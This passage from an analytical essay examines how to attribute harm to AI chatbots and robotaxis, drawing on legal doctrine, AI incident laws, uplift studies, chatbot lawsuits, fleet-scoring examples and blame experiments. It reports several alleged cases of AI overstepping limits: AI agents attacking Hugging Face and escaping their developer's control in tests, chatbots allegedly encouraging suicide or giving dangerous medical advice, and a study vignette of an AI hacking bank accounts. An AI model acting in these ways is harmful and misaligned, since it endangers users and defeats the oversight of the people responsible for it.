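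Hoffmann then applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents, some of which involved several mechanisms. AI failure contributed to 89 of them (45%). In 48 (24%), Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for abuse, because the reports did not identify the model. This matters for attribution because a developer who designs a tool for abuse has a much larger role than one whose general-purpose product a criminal uses. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so an analyst can't attribute them to any company.

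Researchers also disagree about how to code individual cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigned each of 1,331 incidents involving children a single mechanism, the one closest to the harm. Agreement between coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for the kind of harm but 0.67 for the mechanism, and improper and malicious use were among the hardest to tell apart. Recording only the closest mechanism simplifies the data but leaves out earlier contributions that Hoffmann's scheme would record.

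A person who formally makes the decision may have little real choice. Hoffmann describes how the testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to look for cheating in English tests for UK immigrants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS required two staff members to agree before it invalidated a test, yet it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas as a result. US investigators found that in many crashes involving driver-assistance systems, the car had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Setting the attribution factor to 0 in such cases because a human had the final say would hide most of what went wrong.

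### The law of intervening acts

When someone else acts between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, lawyers call it an intervening act. The defendant is usually still liable if the act was foreseeable. If a court considers the act too independent or unexpected, the act becomes a "superseding cause" and the defendant is not liable. The carelessness is still a but-for cause of the harm, but not the legal cause.

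*Weirum v. RKO General*, a 1975 California case, shows that speakers can be liable for harm that results from other people's choices. A radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving by listeners was the risk that the contest created.

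Courts have been more reluctant to impose liability when the intervening act is suicide, which they traditionally treated as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant could be liable only if the negligence had caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse. A hospital can also be liable if it fails to protect a patient it knows to be suicidal. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to place a similar duty on church counsellors who had talked to a suicidal young man.

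Chatbots don't fit these precedents neatly. A company could compare its chatbot to the church counsellors, since it has no custody of the user and no medical licence. A bereaved family could reply that the radio station is the closer comparison, because the counsellors had not designed a commercial product for millions of people.

### Causal wording in AI incident laws

Laws on reporting AI incidents must also specify how closely a system must be connected to a harm. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one,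 even if fault has not been proved.

Under draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025, a wrong AI analysis can indirectly cause an incident when a doctor relies on it and the patient is harmed, so a human decision does not break the causal link. But the law is narrower in other ways. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

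California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, sets a much higher threshold. One kind of reportable incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

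- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A person's involvement has opposite effects in different parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The weapons clause is written for cases where a person misuses the model's help, but a person's involvement in a theft can exclude it from the definition. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $2 billion, the theft could qualify, but if a criminal closely directed the same agent, it probably would not. SB 53 has other categories that don't require harm on this scale, including a loss of control that causes a single death or injury.

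The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more explicit about harm caused by another person. It counted such harm against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or safety measure could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. But the governor signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's, so this test is more useful as an example of how such a rule could work than as a guide to the duties that begin in 2027.

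A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would fall far below California's catastrophic threshold. It could count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, but only if the Act covers the system and the provider considers a causal link reasonably likely. Official reports under these laws will therefore be a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to self-harm.

### Uplift as a test of avoidability

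When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, analysts often measure its "uplift": how much likelier or worse the harm became compared with what the person could have done without it. This is an avoidability test in which the alternative is the same person with their other tools. It can supply an attribution factor:

$$a=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{p_0s_0}{p_1s_1}\right\}$$

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the person succeeds with the system and *s*₁ is the severity of the harm if they do. *p*₀ and *s*₀ are the same quantities without the system.

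Suppose a chatbot raises a fraudster's chance of success with each victim from 2% to 3%. If the loss per victim stays the same, the attribution factor is 1 − 2/3, or one third. If the chatbot also helps the fraudster raise the average loss from $10,000 to $15,000, the expected loss per attempt rises from $200 to $450, and the factor becomes 0.56.

Hoffmann recommends this kind of comparison for misuse tests because a model that can do a harmful task may still add nothing to existing methods. SciHazard's score includes a rating of how much an answer adds to what people can easily find, but only a controlled study can measure what people achieve with the model's help.

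The research organisation Active Site ran such a study in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on biology tasks relevant to misuse, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

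If that estimate applied to real misuse and severity did not change, the attribution factor would be about 0.29, with an interval from 0 to 0.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making no difference and with AI accounting for more than half of the successes. Its participants were beginners using models from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable. Succeeding at a laboratory task is also far from causing harm, which would require further steps that the trial did not include.

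The result of an uplift test depends on what the person is allowed to use in the comparison. If three companies offer equally helpful chatbots, each can argue that a criminal would have got the same help from another. Every company's uplift is then zero, even if the criminal would have failed without any of the chatbots. The seven polluting factories raise the same problem. SB 53 largely avoids it by excluding information only if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind these chatbots. The fair comparison for the whole industry is therefore a world without such models. The rival product is a reasonable baseline for choosing between two companies' products.

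Uplift is harder to apply to self-harm. A fraudster already intends to commit fraud, so a study can hold the intention fixed and measure what the chatbot adds to the fraudster's ability. In a suicide case, the dispute is usually whether the chatbot created or strengthened the intention. Researchers can't ethically randomise suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so the best evidence about a particular case is often the conversation.

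### The chatbot lawsuits

The most prominent case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said that Raine had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

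Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to cause but don't settle it, because a person already at high risk might still have lived without the conversations. In the uplift formula, the existing risk is *p*₀, and the dispute is about how much ChatGPT raised it. If a court had only these probabilities, the "more likely than not" standard would require the chatbot to have more than doubled the risk, since only then does *a* exceed one half. In practice, a jury would also consider the content of the messages and how Raine responded to them.

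The referrals show that OpenAI's safeguard operated repeatedly, but they also suggest that the system had detected signs of danger many times, so it is reasonable to ask why the conversations continued as they did. The Tempe crash raised a similar issue, because the car's sensors detected the pedestrian but its software failed to respond properly.

Plaintiffs in these cases increasingly focus on such design choices. They target a product's guardrails, default settings and marketing, and its procedures for escalating a dangerous conversation, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Defendants often answer that chatbot replies are expressive content and that the claims would impose liability for speech. In an earlier case against Character.AI, the judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and let most of the claims proceed.

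An analyst could test whether a better safeguard would have avoided the harm by giving the same messages to a later model and comparing the replies. This could show that a safer reply was technically possible, but not how the user would have reacted to it. After the first different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation would no longer apply. A stricter safeguard also has drawbacks. Hoffmann notes that guardrails against phishing emails are likely to block legitimate emails too, and a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would leave some people without a useful source of support.

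The coordinated cases are still at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused a user's death. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 lawsuits according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In August, another judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

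States have also sued OpenAI. Florida apparently became the first in June 2026, alleging product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight more states filed in October. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it.

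Other lawsuits concern people who acted on medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The user's choice is a weaker defence here because a user who is given a plan can be expected to follow it. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. An analyst would need to know whether he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, a question about omission like those in NOHARM.

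### Foreseeing one act or a kind of act

The connection is less direct when a user harms someone else. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

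This defence concerns whether OpenAI could foresee one person's act. A company with hundreds of millions of users may be unable to predict what any one of them will do and still be almost certain that some will do serious harm. If one conversation in ten million contributed to a violent act, a billion conversations would contribute to about 100 such acts. Foreseeing that total could justify better safeguards for everyone, even if nobody could have identified a particular attacker.

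California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on foreseeability in a case where no user chose the harm. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and did not adequately monitor its experiments. These claims remain unproven. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026), a spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help show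 that the attack was unforeseeable.

In its suit, the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and it seeks court-ordered changes and penalties. A ruling in its favor therefore might not assign a share of fault that an analyst could use as an attribution factor.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control during tests, although it had made only 27 of them public, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, a count based on public disclosures would have included at most about a third of them. Earlier incidents make later ones easier to foresee, so a metric that counted only foreseeable harm could penalise a company for keeping careful records of its near misses. Counting all harm and reporting foreseeability separately would weaken the incentive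 to avoid keeping such records.

### Why a count of tragedies is not a rate

None of these lawsuits shows how often chatbots cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a related figure, the number of US conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. They started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 850 million weekly users worldwide in December 2025, that is about 1.3 million people a week.

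They then estimated the number of US users of all chatbots and assumed that OpenAI's figures applied to every company:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful replies as a share of exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful replies grew. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave this conclusion a 59% probability. They gave a 10% probability that both exposure and harm per conversation had risen, and a 32% probability that the trends were too unclear to classify.

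The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% figure to both years, so the rise in exposure comes entirely from the growth in users. They based the improvement in replies solely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, in which the estimated share of undesired replies fell from about 60% before August 2025 to 8% from October. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals are probably too high. If the true share of harmful replies were a tenth as large in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same. An error that changed between the years, such as worse performance on rival chatbots as they gained users, could also alter the trend.

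The measure also covers only the chatbot's reply. Analysts don't have to decide what the user would have done, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it can't show how many people were harmed. Incident databases record more of the outcomes but cover far fewer cases. After removing duplicates and general articles from one database, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

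Estimating how many deaths chatbots cause also requires a benchmark, the suicide rate we would expect without them. About 14 in every 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year. If a representative 100 million of them used a chatbot that had no effect on their risk, about 14,000 would still die by suicide each year. Some would have discussed their feelings with the chatbot shortly before, and their conversations might look like evidence that it was responsible.

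A chatbot that raised or lowered its users' risk by 1% would cause or prevent about 140 deaths a year. A few dozen cases from lawsuits and news reports would not be enough to detect either effect. Incident databases also don't record prevented deaths, so a count of tragedies could grow even if chatbots were saving more people than they harmed.

Comparing self-harm rates between users and non-users would not show whether chatbots contribute to self-harm, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. A better approach might be to link usage data to health records, with strong privacy protection, and check whether self-harm among similar users fell after a company replaced its default model with a safer one. Only the companies have the usage data, and the study would need very large numbers of users to detect a small effect.

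## Putting severity and attribution into one score

Combining severity weights and attribution factors gives each fleet one score, but the ranking can depend on which weights and factors the analyst chooses. An invented example with two robotaxi fleets shows how easily the ranking can reverse.

### Two fleets and four scores

Two fleets each drive 10 million miles, and each crash injures one person. Fleet A has 20 minor-injury crashes and is at fault in all of them. Fleet B has eight minor-injury crashes and two serious-injury crashes, and is at fault in two of the minor ones. A reference driver would have avoided all of Fleet A's crashes. In Fleet B's place, the same driver would have avoided the two at-fault crashes, three other minor ones and one serious one.

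The severity weights below come from the US Department of Transportation, which counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death and a serious injury as 0.105.

| Score | Fleet A | Fleet B | Safer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 20 | 10 | B |
| All harm, weighted by severity | 20 × 0.003 = 0.060 | 8 × 0.003 + 2 × 0.105 = 0.234 | A |
| At-fault harm, weighted | 20 × 0.003 = 0.060 | 2 × 0.003 = 0.006 | B |
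| Avoidable harm, weighted | 20 × 0.003 = 0.060 | 5 × 0.003 + 1 × 0.105 = 0.120 | A |

Fleet B looks almost four times as dangerous as Fleet A if we count all harm, but a tenth as dangerous if we count only at-fault harm.

How much the weights matter depends on *r*, the number of minor injuries that count as much as one serious injury. Measured in minor injuries, Fleet A always scores 20. Fleet B scores 8 + 2*r* for all harm and 5 + *r* for avoidable harm. The fleets are therefore equal at

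$$8+2r=20\;\Rightarrow\;r=6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5+r=20\;\Rightarrow\;r=15$$

If a serious injury counts as fewer than six minor ones, Fleet B causes less total harm and less avoidable harm. If it counts as more than 15, Fleet A causes less of both. Between those values, Fleet A causes less total harm but Fleet B causes less avoidable harm. The at-fault ranking is the same whatever the weight, because neither fleet was at fault for a serious injury.

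The Department's weights give a ratio of 35, well above both flip points. Rounding couldn't bring it below either one, since a true minor-injury weight anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035 would put the ratio between 30 and 42.

The source of the injury grades is a bigger problem. Suppose the analyst has only police grades, with an A for each serious injury and a C for each minor one. If these are converted to hospital grades with Wang's tables, and every injury of MAIS 3 or worse counts as 0.105 of a death, an average A is about eight times as bad as an average C. Some of those injuries are worse than MAIS 3, but doubling their value raises the ratio only to about ten. Both ratios fall between the flip points, so Fleet A would be safer by total harm and Fleet B by avoidable harm.

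A small change in attribution can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the analyst attributes to Fleet B all the harm from its two at-fault crashes and a fixed share of the harm from its other crashes. With the Department's weights, Fleet A ranks as safer once that share exceeds 24%.

Fleet B's avoidable score depends heavily on its one serious crash. If the reference driver would have avoided that crash with probability *p*, Fleet B's score is 0.015 + 0.105*p*, which equals Fleet A's when *p* is 43%. At 45%, an analyst who weights the crash by *p* would rank Fleet A as safer, but one who counts only crashes that were more likely than not avoidable would leave it out and rank Fleet B as safer.

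Chance could also explain some of these differences. If the fleets had the same underlying rate of serious crashes and two occurred, one fleet would have both of them half the time. If the fleets were equally safe and had 30 crashes in total, the split would be 20 to 10 or more uneven about one time in ten. Only the at-fault counts, 20 and 2, differ by far more than chance would normally produce.

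### Who should set the attribution factor

Someone has to decide how much of each crash to attribute to the fleet. The operator has the best data but benefits from a low figure. Courts hear both sides but decide few cases and take years to do it.

A regulator could also ask a panel of citizens to divide fault for a sample of crashes, as jurors already do in court. This might help the public trust the metric. But it would distort comparisons with human drivers if people blamed machines more for the same driving, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

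### How strictly people judge machines

Several experiments have found that people blame a fully automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people read stories in which a human driver or an automated car made a mistake and crashed. They blamed the automated cars more, and they blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was complex.

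A second study by Franklin and colleagues, with 317 people, added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get around a stationary vehicle. Automated cars again received more blame overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive. Average blame fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 47 in complex ones.

Participants in the second study thought a mistake was slightly more likely when a machine was driving, so expecting machines to drive better does not seem to explain why people blame them more. Participants may still have wanted machines to meet a higher standard, but the study did not test this.

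Judges show a similar pattern. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) tested 967 trial judges, mostly from the United States, in two studies. In the first, a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. A flash of light from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors. On average, the judges attributed 52% of the fault to the taxi when it was self-driving and 43% when a human drove it, even though they had been told that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

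This difference would affect a fault filter. If the filter counted every crash in which the taxi bore at least half the fault, 67% of the judges would have included the self-driving taxi's crash and 51% would have included the human driver's. An automated fleet that drove exactly like people would then appear to have about 30% more at-fault crashes of this kind.

In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability and the judges only had to set compensation for pain and suffering. For an identical injury, the average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove it. The median was $100,000 in both cases. The averages differed because judges made fewer awards of nothing and somewhat more of at least $1 million against the self-driving taxi. This is another reason not to use compensation as a severity weight.

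The result can reverse when a person and a machine share control. In Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a human or a machine.

When only the backup driver had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, and whether it was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both drivers had failed to act, participants blamed the human more than the machine. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, the gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies (786 and 382 participants) but only 2.6 points in the largest study (2,000 participants).

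The first study also shows that having a human present can reduce the blame a machine receives. A machine that was the main driver scored 68 for a mistake when its backup was another machine, and 57 for the same mistake when its backup was a person. The prosecution of the safety driver after the Tempe crash fits this pattern.

The Society for Risk Analysis reports the opposite result for partly automated cars in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. In what appear to be the same experiments, either the human or the automation was solely responsible for the crash, whereas both made mistakes in the cases where Awad and colleagues found the gap. The automation's failure was also described as a "malfunction" and the human's as inattention, which could have affected the ratings.

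More information can remove the difference. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people about a crash in which either a self-driving car or a human taxi driver collided with another car. Before they knew the details, participants gave the self-driving car an average blame score of 64.0 out of 100 and the human 59.8. They then learned whether the driver had wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, foreseen it, been able to prevent it and tried to prevent it. Their final scores for the two kinds of driver did not differ significantly.

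Trying to prevent the crash, which Stojilović and colleagues call "prevention effort", reduced blame for both. A driver who tries to brake may therefore get less blame than one who does nothing, even if both hit the other car. An avoidability test would treat the two drivers equally unless braking made the outcome less severe.

People also seem to adjust their expectations to what they think machines are good at. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people six traffic scenarios (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2023). Participants blamed the automated car more in five of them and the human more in the sixth, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus.

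In a follow-up study with 200 people, the researchers varied how much warning the scene gave. In one pair of scenarios, pedestrians appeared from in front of either a stopped bus or a stopped lorry. Participants tended to blame the human more when the warning was strong, as with the bus, and the automated car more when it was weak. The effect was small, but it fits the idea that people expect machines to react quickly and humans to anticipate.

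A panel could be too lenient with a robotaxi that drives too fast past a school, because people might not expect a machine to think ahead as a careful human would. An engineer would want the metric to count this kind of failure.

In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues measured how much people blamed human drivers and automated cars for crossing a white line to get around an obstacle or let an ambulance through. When crossing was legal, the 129 participants blamed automated cars more than humans only in emergencies. When it was illegal, 152 other participants blamed automated cars more overall, with an average of 4.54 out of 10 against 3.86 for humans. A third group of 171 also blamed automated cars more for staying in their lane instead of crossing illegally, so the extra blame did not come only from wanting machines to obey the law.

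*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested a case outside driving, in which a user told an AI system to make money and it chose to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average causal score of 80 out of 100 and the user 42. In another study, where the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the AI scored 62 and the user 82. But when the human and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently considered the human more of a cause, even for the same action. This is evidence against a general bias towards blaming machines.

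Together, these experiments suggest that people often judge a fully automated car somewhat more harshly when it makes a mistake by itself, but they do not show that people hold machines to a stricter standard in every situation. The participants also judged short, invented stories, and most of the driving experiments took place before many people had encountered a robotaxi.

### Why blame makes a poor attribution factor

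Even if people blamed humans and machines equally, their ratings would measure something different from what a safety metric needs, because blame can depend on the outcome as well as the driving. In the 2026 experiment on illegal manoeuvres, average blame was 5.49 out of 10 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss. That difference was almost four times the gap in blame between automated and human drivers.

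If blame also rises with crash severity, using it as the attribution factor would count severity twice, once in the weight and again in the factor. The evidence is mixed. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen et al., 2020), a study of 396 people, found no difference between high- and low-severity crashes in how much participants blamed each type of vehicle, though they blamed the government more for severe crashes.

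People also do not reliably base blame on whether someone could have avoided the harm. The clearest evidence comes from *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), a study of 250 people. This Beckers is not the one who wrote the formal definitions of harm. In each of the study's stories, a partly automated car suddenly prompted its driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so in time. The driver was either paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or mind-wandering.

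Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, yet held them about 10 points more responsible on a 100-point scale, whether or not the distraction was intentional. Across all the stories, they assigned far less responsibility to the car and its manufacturer. Blaming a driver for reading the news is defensible, but an engineer still needs to know that the system depended on a person who could not respond in time.

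The blame scores given to different parties can add up to more than 100. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, the average scores for the self-driving car, the taxi company and the injured driver of the other car, each out of 100, total about 168, even without the manufacturer and the programmer. The company's score was 68.4 when the taxi drove itself and 34.8 when a person drove it, so people seem to look beyond a machine for someone to hold responsible.

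Another problem with forcing the shares to add up to 100% is that the result depends on who is on the list. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Of the participants included in this analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

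Three jurors started with exactly the same division in the manuscript case but ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A safety metric would normally treat the company and its system as one party, which gives an attribution factor of 0.55 at the start. By the end, the factor ranges from 0.30 to 0.55, although nobody had learned anything new about what happened. In 73% of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both instead of giving it all to the company. In some of these cases, jurors had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. Even allowing for that, the victim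 or user ended up with extra fault in 27% of cases.

Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges' reactions may soften as automated cars become familiar. If so, a metric based on judges' or jurors' opinions would improve without the cars becoming any safer.

Public opinion is still relevant, and there are reasonable arguments for a stricter standard. For example, a self-driving car's failure may come from decisions that engineers had months to check, while a human driver may have been distracted for only a second. But a regulator can adopt a stricter standard by choosing a more demanding reference driver. Everyone can then see how strict the standard is, and it will not vary from one panel to the next.

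Measuring total harm doesn't require deciding who is to blame. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the main function of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A broken leg is just as bad for the injured person whether people blame the car, its manufacturer or nobody.

Independent reviewers should probably set the attribution factor by applying a published test to the operator's sensor data. Where possible, they should not know who was driving or how badly anyone was hurt. The driver's name seemed to affect the judges' responses. When the human taxi driver was called Bonnie, 60% of judges assigned the driver at least half of the fault, compared with 43% when the driver was called Brad. Reviewers could work from reconstructions that label the vehicles only by number, although unusual behaviour might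 still reveal which one was automated.

At least two reviewers should assess each crash separately and publish how often they agreed. If they can't decide whether a crash was avoidable, they can give a range of scores. For Fleet B, uncertainty about its one avoidable serious crash would give a range of 0.015 to 0.120. That range includes Fleet A's score of 0.060, so the reviewers should report that the ranking is unclear.

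### One score or three figures

Instead of combining everything, an analyst could publish total harm, avoidable harm and at-fault harm separately, with the injuries in each divided by severity:

| Injuries in 10 million miles | Fleet A, minor | Fleet A, serious | Fleet B, minor | Fleet B, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Avoidable | 20 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| At fault | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

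Readers can calculate all four of the earlier scores from this table, but they can't reconstruct the table from a score. Fleet B's 0.234, for example, could also have come from 78 minor injuries. The table also suggests that Fleet A needs to reduce its many small mistakes, while Fleet B needs to get better at handling dangers that other people create.

The case for a single score is that some decisions require a ranking. A city that can license only one fleet has to decide how to weigh Fleet A's minor injuries against Fleet B's serious ones. If the city sees the three figures before deciding which matters most, it can justify either choice. Publishing the weights beforehand lets outsiders check that it applied them consistently. Companies can also choose the figure that favors them, with Fleet B advertising its at-fault record and Fleet A its lack of serious injuries.

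A weighted score also gives operators a reason to work on the worst crashes first. Preventing one of Fleet B's serious injuries would improve its weighted score as much as preventing 35 minor ones, but in a plain count it would help only as much as preventing one minor injury.

But large weights make a score easier to manipulate through small changes in classification. If Fleet B's operator persuaded a reviewer to grade one serious injury as moderate (weight 0.047), the fleet's total would fall by 0.058, almost as much as all of Fleet A's harm. Someone other than the operator should therefore grade the injuries, preferably from medical records.

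An operator can also manipulate each separate figure. It can lower its at-fault figure by disputing blame, and Koopman objects that avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes does not improve this figure. It can lower its avoidable figure by choosing a slow-reacting reference driver or by starting the simulation after its car has approached too fast. It can lower total harm per mile by driving on easier roads, unless the benchmark adjusts for road difficulty.

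Publishing the figures together makes some of these tactics easier to spot. If a company wins more disputes about blame, its at-fault figure will fall while its total stays the same. At-fault harm should rarely exceed avoidable harm, because a driver taking reasonable care would avoid most crashes caused by carelessness. If it does, the test of avoidability may be too lenient.

Reviewers also need to choose which crashes they examine, because letting the company choose would repeat the selection problem in the US truck programme. With only 30 crashes across the two fleets, reviewers could examine them all. For a larger fleet, they could examine every serious crash and a random sample of the minor ones.

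Showing the result under several weights makes the remaining disagreement visible. These scores count a minor injury as 1, so Fleet A always scores 20:

| Minor injuries equal to one serious injury | Fleet B, total harm | Fleet B, avoidable harm | Safer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both count the same) | 10 | 6 | B on both |
| 3 (the AIS grades used as weights) | 14 | 8 | B on both |
| 10 (between the flip points) | 28 | 15 | A on total, B on avoidable |
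| 35 (the Department's fractions) | 78 | 40 | A on both |
| 111 (DALYs) | 230 | 116 | A on both |

The last row compares an open wound that heals in a month with a broken femur that heals in six. Permanent injuries would make the ratio much higher.

A table like this is less useful if the publisher picks the weights after seeing the results, or if companies quote only the row that suits them. The flip points are harder to misuse. Fleet A does less total harm than Fleet B if a serious injury is worse than six minor ones, and less avoidable harm if it is worse than 15. A reader who thinks a broken femur is at least 20 times as bad as a sprained ankle can conclude that Fleet A is safer on both measures. A reader who thinks it is ten times as bad still has to decide whether harm that Fleet B could not have avoided should count against it.
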